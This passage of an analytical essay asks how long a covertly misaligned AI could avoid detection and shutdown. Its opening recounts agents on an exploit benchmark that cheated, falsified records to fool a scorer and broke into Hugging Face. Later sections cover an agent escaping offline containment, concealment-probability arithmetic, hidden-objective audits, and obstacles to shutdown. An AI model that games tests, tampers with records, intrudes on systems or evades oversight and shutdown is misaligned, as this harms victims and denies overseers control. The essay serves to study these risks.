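| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19–20 | An internal alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible |
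| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI took about twelve days to connect its agents with the attack. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini reports that OpenAI admitted some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. Hugging Face acted sooner, locking the agents out about two days after they began spreading through its systems.

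The outage in early July shows how little a partial discovery can achieve. OpenAI noticed a problem, investigated and restarted its tests, and about a day later new agents were exchanging messages again. The new agents had similar tasks and came up with a similar idea, so the old ones didn't have to survive the clean-up.

The attack on Hugging Face ended for reasons other than detection by OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed the agents that stopped on July 12, which included every central coordinator of the attack they could identify. Activity then fell sharply, partly because the attack had turned up little that helped the agents with their tests. Some work could outlast the agent that began it, since one early organiser had passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a bigger budget. But losing all the main coordinators at once seriously damaged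 the group. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, but the investigators did not cover that period.

#### Whom the agents were hiding from

The agents were trying to pass a test. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the rules require, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of finding one another, they had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the problems. They spent most of the following days trying to make those answers look legitimate, because they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked.

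OpenAI wasn't using the kind of scorer that the agents went to great lengths to deceive. The agents could have gotten perfect scores by just handing in their answers.

At least 20% of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. About 7% falsified some entries, apparently as small-scale trials. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. They did not appear interested in disguising their written reasoning, which people could read and later did. When Hugging Face locked the agents out, one guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered, apparently without considering that somebody had found them.

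The agents may have been bad at concealment. They caused an outage and left an enormous written record, and their victim threw them out. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents were weak at stealth. But they may also have barely tried to hide from people, in which case the incident can't show how well they would have hidden if they had tried.

The second reading fits the agents' own reasoning better, but the first still has some support, because the agents misjudged even the observer they did try to fool. A system hiding from its developer for a year would need a much more accurate idea of who was watching and what they could see.

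On either reading, twelve days is a poor guide to how long a group that tried to hide would last. Such a group might have gone unnoticed for longer, since OpenAI failed to spot one that made little effort to avoid human attention. But it would have had to give up much of the communication that let these agents do things none could have done alone. OpenAI also says it has since improved its monitoring, so the same behaviour might not last twelve days again.

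The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and they made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies from the agents but can't rule them out. People who discover a large AI project may therefore still depend on other AI systems to work out what it was for.

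### Competence over days and secrecy over years

METR's best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, judged by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, though people often misread it as how long an agent can work by itself. An agent that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person.

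METR's older set of tasks could not reliably measure models' time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the measurements with a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year of 50 weeks in about 20 months.

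That extrapolation is shaky, though the growth rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the one-year mark about four months earlier or later.

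Performance on real work may matter more than performance on METR's measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on that measure with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap would take five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate, and Naam finds that the gap is widening.

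Models do worst where success is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in one part of the update, models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although newer models are now rated "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

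The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave models its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested newer models, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees.

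A system in hiding would need this kind of judgement to work out from indirect signs whether anyone suspected it. A system that mistakes its own error for a discovery could easily misread those signs. But these results describe current models, and a misaligned AGI would presumably have overcome at least some of these weaknesses.

Reliability would remain a problem even for a more competent system. A model that fails half its week-long tasks can still be very useful, because people can discard the failures and try again, but a hidden system can't take back a mistake that reveals its aims.

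Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of a model, each copy does 100 tasks a day, and one task in a million contains a revealing mistake. That makes about 36 such mistakes a year. The system would have about a 69% chance of going undetected for the year if people recognised 1% of them, and less than a 3% chance if they recognised 10%. To have a 90% chance of making no revealing mistakes that year, it would need an error rate of about one in 350 million tasks.

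By this calculation, a system that has to keep up a deception in every task is more likely to be caught than one that merely has hidden aims. Most tasks might give the second system no reason to behave differently from an aligned one, so it would have nothing to conceal while doing them. It would mainly risk detection in the few cases where its aims conflicted with its instructions. That would help it stay hidden for longer, but it would also have fewer chances to advance its aims.

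### How often auditors find a hidden aim

Since good conduct can't reveal a system's aims, researchers have tried looking for them directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue the concealed aim of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. They then gave it to four teams that knew neither the aim nor how the model had been trained. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed.

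Human audits are slow, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried automating them in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. An AI auditor working alone found the planted aim 13% of the time. Combining the results of many separate investigations raised this to 42%.

Repeated audits could expose a hidden aim even if each had a low chance of success. If monthly audits each had an independent 13% chance of finding the aim, the chance of finding it within a year would be about 81%. But real audits would not be independent. Auditors who missed the aim because they looked in the wrong place would probably miss it again the next month unless they changed their methods.

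These experiments may also make the problem look easier than it is. The researchers had planted the aim, so there was something to find, and the model had no long-term plan that depended on defeating the audit. An aim that arose by accident in training might be vaguer, and the training data might contain no obvious trace of it. On the other hand, a developer would have far longer than the teams did and could compare the model with earlier versions.

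Success rates also leave out false alarms. Suppose one model in a hundred has a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit flags 75% of those models and 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 13% of the flagged models would have such an aim. A company that knew this might reasonably want more evidence before it withdrew a valuable model, and a dangerous model could stay in use in the meantime.

### Spies and computer intruders

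People have kept dangerous secrets from watchful employers for many years. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, first spied for Moscow in 1979, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2001. A 2003 review by the US Justice Department's inspector general divides his spying into three periods, separated by gaps of several years. Aldrich Ames of the CIA spied from 1985 until 1994. Both men did their ordinary jobs throughout, and in that respect they are more like an authorised system with hidden aims than a rogue deployment.

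Computer intruders usually stay hidden for much less time. The median time they spent in a network before anyone discovered them fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024, according to Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins. Extortion explains part of the fall, because criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves.

The median is a poor guide to how long the most careful intruders stay hidden. The intruders in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which came to light in December 2020, had been active since at least March, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. If every intrusion had the same constant chance of being detected each day, and the median time to detection were 11 days, only about 1 in 24 million would last nine months. Long intrusions are much more common than that because most intruders are quick or careless but a few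 are patient and skilled. Averages across AI incidents could mislead in the same way if most of the agents involved, like those in July, made little effort to hide from people.

These comparisons have three weaknesses. The records include only spies and intruders who were caught, so they omit any who lasted longer because nobody found them. An AI developer can read much of a model's reasoning and test copies of it in thousands of invented situations, which an employer can't do with a spy. An authorised AI system also runs on machines that its developer or a supplier can inspect, whereas a network intruder usually works from computers that the victim doesn't control.

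Other differences favour the AI. A model can run as thousands of copies, while a spy is one person with limited time. The model's developer may also ask it to help monitor other models or design the next one. But Hanssen and Ames had foreign governments to pay and protect them, and a misaligned AGI might have no outside help.

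## Whether people could carry out a shutdown

Finding a hidden AI system only helps if somebody can then stop it. How hard it is to stop depends mainly on who controls the computers it runs on.

### When one company controls everything

A system is easiest to shut down when it runs on its developer's own computers, in places the developer knows about. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, who described RAND's extinction study, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable."

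Companies usually want to stop one job without stopping everything else. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every model workload on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system stops working, model output stops too, so a breakdown shouldn't leave models running unsupervised.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company's main safeguards change as a model moves from research to use by employees and then by the public. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarises the details. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees use a model for ordinary work, it can access the internet, the company's internal messages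 and its source code. OpenAI still monitors the model at this stage but depends more on alignment, which would already have failed in a system with hidden aims.

The 35 seconds also start only once someone decides to stop the job. On September 20, 2026, an agent contacted an outside chatbot while working on a training task that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the person who acknowledged the alert had been able to stop the run in 35 seconds and had done so immediately, the episode would have lasted less than 20 minutes. The agent was trying to answer a research question and doesn't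 seem to have resisted being stopped, so this was an ordinary equipment failure.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 while it investigated. It added two independent barriers and decided not to resume training the model involved. It also had its strongest models attack the new containment, and they found further weaknesses (OpenAI, *Securing our frontier model training environment*). This was the company's second pause in about a month. In August it had stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but its security upgrades at the time proved insufficient (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

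These pauses are evidence that a company in a race would sometimes stop its own work. They are weaker evidence that it would withdraw a system other people rely on, because both pauses affected research and no hospital or business lost a service.

OpenAI has also made pausing a run the default when the evidence is unclear. Fortune (2026) reports that its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate, made with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have called in its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The rule doesn't help when a system's conduct never sets off an alert.

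### When the developer can't or won't stop it

A shutdown becomes harder when one company makes the model, another adapts it and a third owns the computers. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that if the companies failed to act, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut off a system's electricity quickly.

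They describe six stages of response, which become costlier and less precise as they go on.

| Stage | Who acts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system and cancel its access | The developer or cloud provider | The system has access that nobody knows about |
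| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Order others to disconnect the facility | Network companies and the data centre's operator | Many private companies must comply, under laws that are untested or unsuitable |
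| 6. Cut grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system is using computers abroad |

An authority would need the last stage only if the earlier ones had failed. Colgan and colleagues give four reasons the earlier stages might fail: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the system has compromised the controls, or people can't agree quickly enough that the situation is out of control. A capable system would have an interest in causing all four, so they could easily occur together.

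The white paper's example is a system of moderate ability in a known location. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial computer security work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts money from them. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version or the machines, so it can't switch the agent off.

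Someone could still turn off the machines, but if the firm and the data centre refused, officials would probably have to go to court. Colgan and colleagues consider going to court the realistic way to force a shutdown and call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop".

They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. One is that officials might not know where the system is. Running a dangerous system takes far less computing power than making it, so the places that could run it are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have made it.

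Backup power is another obstacle to a shutdown. Data centres have their own supplies because their customers expect them to keep running through a power cut, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which these supplies kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line led data centres in Virginia to take about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid and switch to their own supplies, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Generators eventually run out of fuel, so cutting the grid connection might still work if nobody delivered more, but it would take time.

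The remaining difficulties are largely legal and institutional. A utility that can physically disconnect a building may not know whether it is allowed to, who can order it to, or who pays if the order is a mistake. A power cut would also stop the work of any other customers in the building. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might ignore these questions in a national emergency. They chose a more moderate danger because people would still be arguing about the law.

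The analysis has an important condition, which appears in a footnote: the system can't quickly re-establish itself somewhere else. If it can do that faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work. In simplified form, people need

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the order < time to re-establish elsewhere.

Suppose a system would need ten days to re-establish itself elsewhere. If a court order takes six days and carrying it out takes one, people have to discover the problem within three days. If a law agreed in advance cut the wait for an order to one day, they would have eight days. Faster legal procedures can therefore make up for slower detection, but only while moving is difficult for the system.

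How much of this matters depends on the kind of covert autonomy. If an authorised system with hidden aims runs only at its developer, the developer can skip to the third stage, and the main question is whether it wants to shut the system down. A rogue deployment inside the same company is harder to locate, but the company owns the machines and doesn't need a court's permission to turn them off. The later stages matter most for a system that has spread beyond its developer or was never under the developer's control.

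### A system spread around the world

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a rogue AI that has spread across the world and is about to threaten human wellbeing or the survival of governments. Vermeer examines three extreme responses that a country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice.

People could try to shut down an AGI with an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded at high altitude produces this burst of energy, which can damage electronics over a wide area. In 1962, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out streetlights in Hawaii, roughly 900 miles away. A pulse can't be aimed only at the computers running an AI, so it could also damage power grids, water systems, hospitals and the communications people would need to organise a recovery. Other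 nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war.

A global internet shutdown might keep an AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. But the internet has so many cables and so much built-in redundancy that disconnecting it could be practically impossible, as 112.ua notes in an article on the paper. Even a successful shutdown would leave each copy running on its own machine, and it would interrupt payments, emergency services and the search for those copies.

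People might build specialised AI agents, or "hunter/killer" agents, to track down and disrupt a rogue system. This would do less physical damage than a nuclear explosion, but Hall calls it far more speculative. The agents would have to operate on computers whose owners hadn't agreed to it. People would also need to build and test the agents beforehand, and keep yet another powerful AI system under control.

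Vermeer finds that each option might fail and could cause serious collateral damage. He told Hall that a worldwide effort would be "an almost impossible thing to do", though he thought local action could have been enough in the incidents seen so far.

The paper describes itself as preliminary and leaves out slower measures. If a system had spread but wasn't about to cause a catastrophe, governments and companies might do better to remove its copies site by site over several months. That would require cooperation between countries and good information about where the copies were. A hidden system might survive for a long time because nobody had enough reason to use the drastic options or enough information to use the gradual one.

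RAND has also studied how a government might respond in such an emergency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, which had gained control of robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. In each run, participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss the country's options and recommend a response to the president.

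The exercise begins after concealment has ended, when everyone can see that something is badly wrong, so it tests a government's response to an open attack better than its willingness to act on suspicion. Even so, the participants had to diagnose the problem before they could recommend anything, and a president would still have had to accept their recommendation and somebody else would have had to carry it out.

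### Deciding to pull the plug

People would usually discover a hidden system through something like a strange log entry, an ambiguous test result or a worried employee. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that people would have to judge when a shutdown was justified, perhaps before they had all the information.

A simple calculation shows how the cost of a shutdown affects that judgement. Suppose the shutdown works and costs C, whether or not it was necessary. If people leave a dangerous system running, they lose L. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. Shutting it down is worthwhile if

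pL > C, or p > C/L.

If a shutdown costs $10 million and a dangerous system would do $1 billion of damage, people should shut the system down once they think there is more than a 1% chance that it is dangerous. If hospitals and businesses have come to depend on the system, so that the shutdown costs $200 million, they should wait until the chance is above 20%. A flag from the audit in the earlier example, where about 13% of flagged models had a dangerous hidden aim, would justify a shutdown in the first case but not in the second.

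Dependence, the property that Sourbut expects to cause trouble first, can protect a system from shutdown without anyone being foolish. A hospital that uses an AI to schedule operations or check prescriptions may have good reason to object to a shutdown, since it could hurt patients. If the hospital has dismissed the staff who used to do this work, it may have no safe way to stop using the AI immediately.

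The company deciding whether to shut a system down may also face different costs from everybody else. Suppose a dangerous system would cause $1 billion in damage, and the company would bear only a tenth of that but the whole cost of a shutdown. If the shutdown costs $10 million, the company will want to be more than 10% sure that the system is dangerous, instead of the 1% that would be enough if it bore all the damage. If the shutdown costs $200 million, no evidence would make it worthwhile for the company on these figures, because even a certain disaster would cost it only $100 million.

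Real companies would also worry about their reputations, lawsuits and the people who might be harmed, which should make them more cautious. But Vermeer doubts this would be enough. He told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and weakens its competitive position.

The industry's reaction to OpenAI's August pause gives his concern some support. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Both companies were slowing some releases, but neither was stopping development. Anthropic may have been right, but a company that had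 failed to detect a hidden aim in its model could sincerely say the same thing.

The same reasoning makes the global options hard to justify. If a measure has only a probability s of working, the condition becomes p > C/(sL). If an electromagnetic pulse would do half as much harm as the AI and had a 60% chance of stopping it, a government would need to be more than 83% sure that the AI was that dangerous before using the pulse. It would probably never be that sure about a system that had done nothing openly hostile.

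It is also unclear who would make the decision. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that proposals for kill switches leave open who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. The paper cites a September 2026 poll in which about six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. The poll suggests there would be public support for stopping a dangerous system, but it is weaker evidence of how people would react if their hospital or employer had to stop using a system that was only suspected of being dangerous.

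### Removing the obstacles in advance

Someone who expects people to win can reply that most of these obstacles are organisational. It takes no new science to give an official the authority to order a shutdown, write a contract that lets a developer switch off an adapted model, or keep an older system ready for a hospital. If people have a few years before a misaligned AGI exists, they could do all of this first.

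OpenAI's progress between its failed shutdown in September and its central halt system in November somewhat supports that reply. Commercial products are appearing too. Scribner describes one from MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, that lets a customer halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. Stopping only part of a system makes it less disruptive to act on a weak suspicion. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies also need to decide beforehand how they will respond, and that "they have no prayer" without the right policies.

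The most detailed legal proposal among these is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would initially apply to companies that give others access to an AI system, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and use a model that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users' access, and suspend particular accounts.

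The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act after a "covered incident". These incidents include:

- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
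- a loss-of-control scenario, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend, outside structured testing.

The last two would cover most forms of covert autonomy. The government could act before anyone was hurt, which would be a large improvement on having to find a suitable law after the damage begins. But the Secretary must first determine that an incident *has occurred*. An audit that left a 13% chance of a hidden aim might not be enough, even when a simple comparison of costs favoured a shutdown.

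Under the bill, a company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, and could later go to court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records so that investigators could examine them and a mistaken shutdown could be reversed. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures than a shutdown, such as slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities.

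The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. If a backup lowered the cost of shutdown in the example above from $200 million to $20 million, the probability needed to justify acting would fall from 20% to 2%, and the 13% audit result would be more than enough. A good backup might therefore improve people's ability to stop a system as much as a faster switch would. But the backup has to be usable, and an earlier version from the same developer might have the same hidden aim.

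A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine would be more than 14 times its daily revenue, which would be hard to ignore. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose less than 15% of its daily revenue, and might accept the fine if a rival were about to overtake it. The government could also take the company to court.

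Reporting would be slower. Companies would have 15 days to tell the government about an incident after becoming aware of it. The main events of the Hugging Face attack, from the agents' new message board to OpenAI's public admission, took 13 days, so an authority that relied on these reports could learn of a similar incident only after it had ended.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. That seems a little unfair to this bill, which would require a working shutdown capability and let the government check compliance with an order. But the bill might fall short in their own example, because the mid-sized firm might earn too little to be covered, and the developer, which probably would be covered, has no control over the adapted agent. As introduced, the bill also places no general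 duty on data centres, network companies or utilities, which have to act in the later stages of the Brown ladder. The Secretary could widen the definition of a covered company by rule.

The AI kill switch bill was still in committee in Congress in mid-September 2026, Hall reported. In August, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quoted Lieu saying that recent hacking by AI agents made the bill urgent. Other governments may not follow. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The headline's warning about superintelligences "created in the US" reflects a limit of national laws, since a country can be harmed by a system it has no power to stop.

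A more ambitious proposal is to build the control into the chips. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, suggested that advanced AI chips should need a valid licence to operate. Nitzberg describes a similar idea, in which each chip stops unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. People could then stop the chips by not giving permission, without having to find every building that houses them. Scribner reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be much harder to circumvent. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to use it.

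A chip licensing scheme would do little about chips already in use without it. It would also give whoever issued the licences enormous power over ordinary businesses, and a failure of the licensing system could shut down hospitals and everything else that relied on licensed chips. Governments might reasonably hesitate to build such a system, even if they trusted themselves to use it well.

People may also fail to prepare. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urged governments to help protect model weights, and urged both governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures. More than a year later, Colgan and colleagues found that US officials still had no quick, lawful way to cut power to an escaped system.

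The reply that people can prepare is therefore strongest when the developer of a system with hidden aims also runs it. The developer can test its shutdown switch, keep a substitute ready and agree on the evidence that will trigger a pause. If the system runs on other companies' machines, better laws could save days, which may be enough if the system can't move quickly. If it is spread across many countries, no single government could remove all the obstacles by changing its own laws.

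## How long the system would depend on human upkeep

Even if nobody switches a system off, the machines it runs on will eventually wear out. In an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger argues that this should worry even a very powerful AI. He is responding to Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that losing to such a system could look like everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. Heninger replies that both sides can lose a conflict, and that by killing everyone the AI would probably doom itself too.

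The AI's electricity comes from a grid that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years, and people make new ones through one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the knowledge this takes is unwritten. Engineers learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed these people before proving it could do their work would risk losing its electricity and its supply of new chips.

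Heninger considers four objections:

- *The AI could work out how to do everything itself.* Perhaps, but it couldn't be confident without trying. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but most people have such hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.
- *It could test the skills first.* People would notice this much more easily than they would notice deception about its aims, because the tests would involve making semiconductors or maintaining a power grid.
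- *It could enslave or persuade the people who have the skills.* It would need all the relevant people, who live all over the world. That seems much harder than persuading a small group it had picked.
- *It might not care about dooming itself.* An AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone. Heninger grants that murder-suicide happens among humans and that the possibility deserves attention.

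The reply about testing is weaker if the AI is an authorised system with hidden aims. Chip makers and electricity companies have commercial reasons to automate, so they might ask it to practise many of these skills as part of its job. Practising the whole chain without any people would be much harder to explain, though.

One commenter on the essay agrees that an AI would need people for "more than zero days" but complains that Heninger never tries to solve the problem from the AI's point of view. In the replies to a copy on the forum LessWrong, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, one reader argues that an AI able to kill everyone at once would already have secured its independence. Another expects the easiest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. A third worries about an AI that is capable enough to cause a disaster but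 too foolish to see that it will need maintenance afterwards, in which case its dependence on human upkeep would not protect anyone.

### Free maintenance for a hidden system

A system that stays hidden doesn't have to maintain its own hardware. When a chip fails in a data centre, a technician replaces it because the owner wants the machine to keep earning money. The technician doesn't need to know the software's aims, so a product with hidden aims gets the same maintenance as any other. A rogue deployment does too, because the company maintains all its machines whether or not it knows what is running on them.

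Depending on human upkeep therefore does not limit how long the system can stay autonomous in secret. The dependence matters once people discover the system or it openly breaks with them, because they can then refuse to maintain it.

Refusing maintenance stops a computer slowly, so people who control the machines would do better to turn them off. The refusal would matter more if the system had found a host that wouldn't shut it down, such as a company or country that profited from it. The host could keep the electricity on, but it would probably still need chips and spare parts from elsewhere. Outsiders could put pressure on the host for years by withholding those supplies, even if they couldn't enter the building.

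Dependence on people also gives a system a reason to stay hidden for longer, which gives them more chances to find it. As in RAND's extinction study, an AI that wanted lasting control would eventually have to operate without human support. If it expected to need people for another five years and faced a 2% risk of discovery each month, it would have about a 30% chance of staying hidden for that long. With a 5% monthly risk, the chance would be about 5%.

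### What breaks, and how often

Hardware failures are routine in large AI data centres. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained a model on about 16,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation. Meta attributed about 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware again caused 78% of them. GPU memory was the most common cause. They estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes.

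These numbers overstate how fragile AI hardware would be for a system that only needed to keep running. In most large training jobs, all the GPUs work in sync, so one failure can stop the whole job. Copies of a finished model can run separately, so that a broken server stops only the copies that use it.

Many failures also need no repair. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of a 256-GPU system in which restarting the software fixed 73% of failures. But across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, restarting on the same hardware fixed only 22.7%. These figures differ so much that it is hard to say how much of the work needs a technician.

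A smaller cluster better shows what a modest site would face. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes 504 GPUs in 63 servers, three of them spares. Operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or about one every three days. Ten produced an error code that identified the fault. Under the chip maker's classification, two of the ten required restarting a program, six required resetting a GPU and two required rebooting a server. None automatically required a new part. However, more than half of the times operators set a machine aside, it was one of the same three servers, which suggests that some machines kept causing trouble.

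Other hardware does need outside help. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience, in which hardware failure rates were 2–5% a month and many failures required repair by the vendor. As a rough illustration, suppose those percentages are the share of working machines that fail each month, and that nobody repairs the failed machines. The first row of the table shows a milder case, in which most faults clear after a restart and only 0.5% of machines are lost for good each month.

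| Permanent losses per month | Still working after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% | 83% | 74% |
| 2% | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | 5% |

Even in the worst row, half the machines still work after the first year. A system with far more computing power than it needed could survive those losses for a long time.

The table assumes that machines fail one at a time, but a failed cooling system or power supply could stop all of them at once. Cooling caused only 2 of 678 interruptions in Salpekar and colleagues' records, but people were maintaining it throughout, so the figure is weak evidence of what would happen if they left. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that midday heat changed training speed by 1–2%.

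### Could a small data centre look after itself?

Some people think a small data centre could run for years with very little help. Solar panels can work for decades without a grid, and a system that knew its chips were irreplaceable could run them gently and keep them cool and clean. A few crude robots could replace broken parts with ones salvaged from other machines. On this view, the system would not need to rebuild the chip industry quickly, because the world already has an enormous stock of chips.

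Others reply that the electricity would fail first. Power grids need constant attention and might collapse within days or weeks if everyone stopped working, and backup generators run out of fuel. The system would then need power before it could build anything else.

The two sides are partly talking about different machines. The reply is convincing for a huge data centre that draws its power from the grid, but much less so for a small one with its own solar panels. But even a small site, with a cluster the size of Lablup's, would draw something like a megawatt at full load. Supplying that day and night from sunlight would take tens of acres of panels and a great many batteries.

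The optimistic scenario also depends on people being dead, powerless or uninterested. People looking for the system could find the panels and disconnect them. A small data centre that can run by itself would therefore help a system that had already defeated people or had a host protecting it, but would do little for one that people had discovered and wanted to stop.

### What independence would require

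Replacing machines takes far more capability than keeping a fixed stock of them running. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists five groups of technologies, 21 in all, that AI systems would need to maintain themselves indefinitely in the physical world. The last column of this table adds who provides each kind of support while a system is still hidden.

| Group | Examples | Who provides it for a hidden system |
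|---|---|---|
| Hardware (7 technologies) | Finding and repairing faults, making parts, self-replication | Technicians and manufacturers |
| Resources (3) | Energy supply, acquiring raw materials | Electricity companies, mines and suppliers |
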